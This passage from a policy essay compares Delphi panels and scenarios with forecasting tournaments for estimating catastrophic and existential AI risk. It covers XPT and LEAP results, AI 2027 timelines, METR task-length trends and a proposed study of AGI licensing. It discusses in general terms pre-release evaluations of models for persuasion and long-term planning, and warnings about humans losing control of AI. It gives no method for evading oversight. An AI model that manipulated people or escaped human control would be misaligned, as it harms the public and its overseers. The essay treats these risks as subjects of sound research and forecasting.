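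Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This lends some support to the State of the Future Index, which relies heavily on fitted curves. But the formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

Another substitute rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the XPT, those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Their judgement may be better, but the test measures how well they know other forecasters' opinions, so a person can score well by correctly predicting a mistake the whole group shares.

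A more promising approach is to look for early events that would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and think that a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If seeing the sign would raise the estimate to 3%, then not seeing it should lower the estimate to 0.5%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1%.

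Researchers can also ask for forecasts of smaller disasters, which can eventually be scored. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The same panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, stresses that any such probability depends on how severe an event must be to count. Accurate forecasts of the smaller disasters would be only indirect evidence that forecasts of the larger one are accurate.

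Even short-run forecasting questions can exclude important events. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The organisers did not count this because the models had already been released, so the forecast remained unresolved. They were right to stick to their wording, but anyone interested in whether governments would act still learned a great deal from the suspension.

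### Working out how things go wrong

A probability does not tell a regulator what to inspect. For that, someone has to describe how the harm would come about.

Existential-risk researchers often write a threat model, which describes one specific harm, who or what could cause it, and every step leading to it. In David Wood's scenario, the steps leading to a fictional pandemic succeed because Wood wrote them that way. Researchers writing a threat model would instead ask how much the AI adds to what a textbook already offers, which materials the attackers would have to buy, and who might notice the order.

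An evaluation then tests one of the steps on a real AI. For example, Schuett and colleagues describe how OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center to check GPT-4 for abilities such as persuasion and long-term planning before its release. The Project's methods include no such test, so its panellists can say that an AGI should not manipulate people but cannot find out whether a particular model is able to.

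Evaluations cover only models that already exist and steps that somebody has thought of. They also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach near-perfect scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions sometimes turn up in the training data. Wood's story is mostly about politicians ignoring a warning. No laboratory test shows whether they will, but a scenario is a good way to notice that they might.

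*AI 2027* lies somewhere between a scenario and a forecast. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will bring AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It gives dates, so readers can check it and its writers can revise it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the writer who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

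LEAP's experts are far more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. Their definition requires an AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This demanding definition explains some of the 23-year gap, but probably not all of it.

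One of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts already looks too slow. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI models to be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2030. The forecast uses a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which defines a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's highest figure at that success rate in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. In November, METR reported that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure kept pace, it passed eight hours around October 2026. Even at the 2019 to 2025 average of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours by early 2027.

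Treaty negotiators cannot start again whenever forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on triggers for reviewing their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to complete several-week software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research. This would suit an AGI convention, because countries that disagree about when AGI will arrive could still agree on what to do when a trigger is met.

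### Choosing which futures to describe

The Project's five scenarios came from five authors. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead started by listing 25 factors that could shape advanced AI. Its staff narrowed these to nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research, whether a reliable method of alignment exists, and whether at least 20 countries, including China and the United States, sign a binding safety agreement. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives $2^9=512$ possible worlds. They then removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into broad types.

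CFG excluded worlds with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. It also excluded worlds with neither automated research nor reliable alignment, because misalignment would be less dangerous there. Applied literally, these two rules remove 192 of the 256 slow-progress worlds, where AI research is not automated, and none of the 256 fast-progress worlds.

That is reasonable if policymakers most need help with fast progress, but it means that the number of CFG's scenarios with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. For example, CFG considered large-scale misuse of powerful AI models that anyone can download more relevant to policy, so it left out the case in which no such misuse happens, though it says this case is not unlikely.

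CFG's staff admit that judgements of plausibility are subjective, and they asked outside experts to challenge theirs. They also published the nine questions they kept and their reasons for dropping 13 others. The Project could do the same for its next set of scenarios with very little effort, and readers would know which futures its writers had considered and rejected.

### What each side gives up

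Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) concluded in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that no single method is best. They collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, their accessibility to researchers with few resources, and their usefulness for communication and policy. Baum replied that better analysis would need large investments and should help people make decisions instead of being an academic exercise.

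By these standards, the Project's methods are cheap and easy to explain but not very rigorous. A forecasting tournament is more rigorous, but it takes months, and both sides found the XPT tiring. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

Wide participation measurably reduces accuracy when the task is forecasting. On the XPT's short-run questions, educated members of the public did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. An existential-risk researcher could fairly question forecasts from a panel that the Project recruited through its contacts and never tested. The Project could respond by giving its panellists some short-run questions and publishing the best forecasters' answers alongside the full panel's. It should not assume that AI specialists would forecast best,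 since the XPT's experts were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters.

Futures researchers have an equally fair complaint about who sits on existential-risk panels. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and gives much of its attention to existential risk. Part of the gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% may therefore reflect their social circles. Sarma and colleagues also find that AGI forecasting draws on too few disciplines, and would like it to include more historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists.

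Accurate forecasts don't determine who should decide whether to release an AGI. Even if everyone agreed that a certain AGI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several diseases, people would still disagree about whether to release it, and an excellent Brier score wouldn't give anyone the right to decide for everyone else. This is the best argument for asking people in many countries. But nobody elected the Delphi's participants, and very few of them were in Africa. Governments can use the participants' comments to anticipate objections, but the ratings are no substitute for consent.

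The Project covers 15 Global Challenges and refuses to rank them, while existential-risk researchers concentrate on a few worst cases. Concentrating makes sense if one danger is much larger than the others. The median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that separating them no longer made sense, which is close to the Project's view that its Challenges depend on one another. LEAP's organisers have also broadened its scope, and now ask about cybercrime and large democracies turning authoritarian, neither of which necessarily causes deaths.

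In a public survey connected with the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested those groups. A futures researcher could reasonably conclude that some of these numbers reflect the format of the question rather than people's beliefs about the risk.

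Governments that plan without putting numbers on the risks still have to judge likelihood and harm, because they cannot prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. But a ministry that prepares for secret AGI projects and neglects AI-driven unemployment has made such a judgement, and other people will find it harder to challenge if the ministry never writes down a figure.

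### People in both camps

Funding and people link the two communities, despite their different methods. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the Project's AGI study. Jaan Tallinn co-founded that institute and also Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which published the paper by Beard and colleagues on its website. He was one of the 55 thinkers in Phase 1 and later sat on Glenn's AGI Panel, as did Stuart Russell and José Villalobos.

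The methods have mixed as well. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) reviewed ways of estimating the chance of human extinction. Two of those methods used tools familiar to futurists: systematic scans for signs of change, and scenarios that people read before giving a probability. CFG's staff exchanged ideas with the team behind *AI 2027*. RAND, where Delphi began, published the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, who thank *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for his comments. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it.

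This overlap has helped Glenn reach scientists he might not otherwise have met. It also makes agreement between the two camps weaker evidence than it seems. When the AGI Panel and well-known existential-risk researchers both warn about losing control of AI, some of the same people are behind both warnings.

### A study that would use both

Futures researchers and forecasters could learn more from one joint study than from further separate ones. Glenn's plan for national licences would be a good subject, because its success depends on something people can observe within a few years: whether companies evade it. The study might work like this:

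1. **Write the questions.** Specialists in threat models describe how a company could build an AGI without a licence, and choose events that will have clear answers by the end of 2029. One might be an accident in which an unlicensed AI does at least $100 million of damage in a given country.
2. **Recruit three panels.** One consists of AI specialists from a published invitation list, one of superforecasters, and one of people whom the Nodes recruit in equal numbers from each region of the world.
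3. **Vary what people see.** Half of each panel, chosen at random, first reads a scenario about the secret project. Everyone then answers without seeing anyone else's forecast. A second random half sees the group's median and reasons before revising, and the rest revise without them.
4. **Compare policies.** Everyone forecasts each event twice, once for a country that has licences with unannounced inspections and once for a country that has licences alone.
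5. **Ask about values separately.** Participants rate how acceptable each policy is, and the organisers publish every point on the scale.
6. **Score the forecasts in 2030.** The organisers compare the panels with one another, with a simple trend and with an AI forecaster.

Comparing the random halves would show whether reading a vivid story makes people overestimate a danger, and whether feedback in a Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or only more alike. Comparing the three panels would show whether the Nodes' recruits know things about their own countries that the specialists miss. If adding the recruits' forecasts lowered the group's error, the Project would have evidence it lacks today that wide participation improves forecasts.

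The fourth step matters most to a government. If the panel gave the accident a 15% chance without inspections and 5% with them, its estimate would be that inspections prevent two in three such accidents, and legislators could compare that benefit with the cost of inspections. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind, because a probability alone does not show whether any particular action would change it. The panel would need to choose the event carefully, though. If it forecast how many secret projects would be discovered, a country with inspections might look worse simply because its inspectors found more of them.

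Each country will have at most one of the two policies, so the organisers could score at most half of the forecasts for it. Including a dozen countries would help if some adopt inspections and others do not. Even then, countries that choose inspections may be more careful in other ways, so inspections might not be the only reason they have few accidents.
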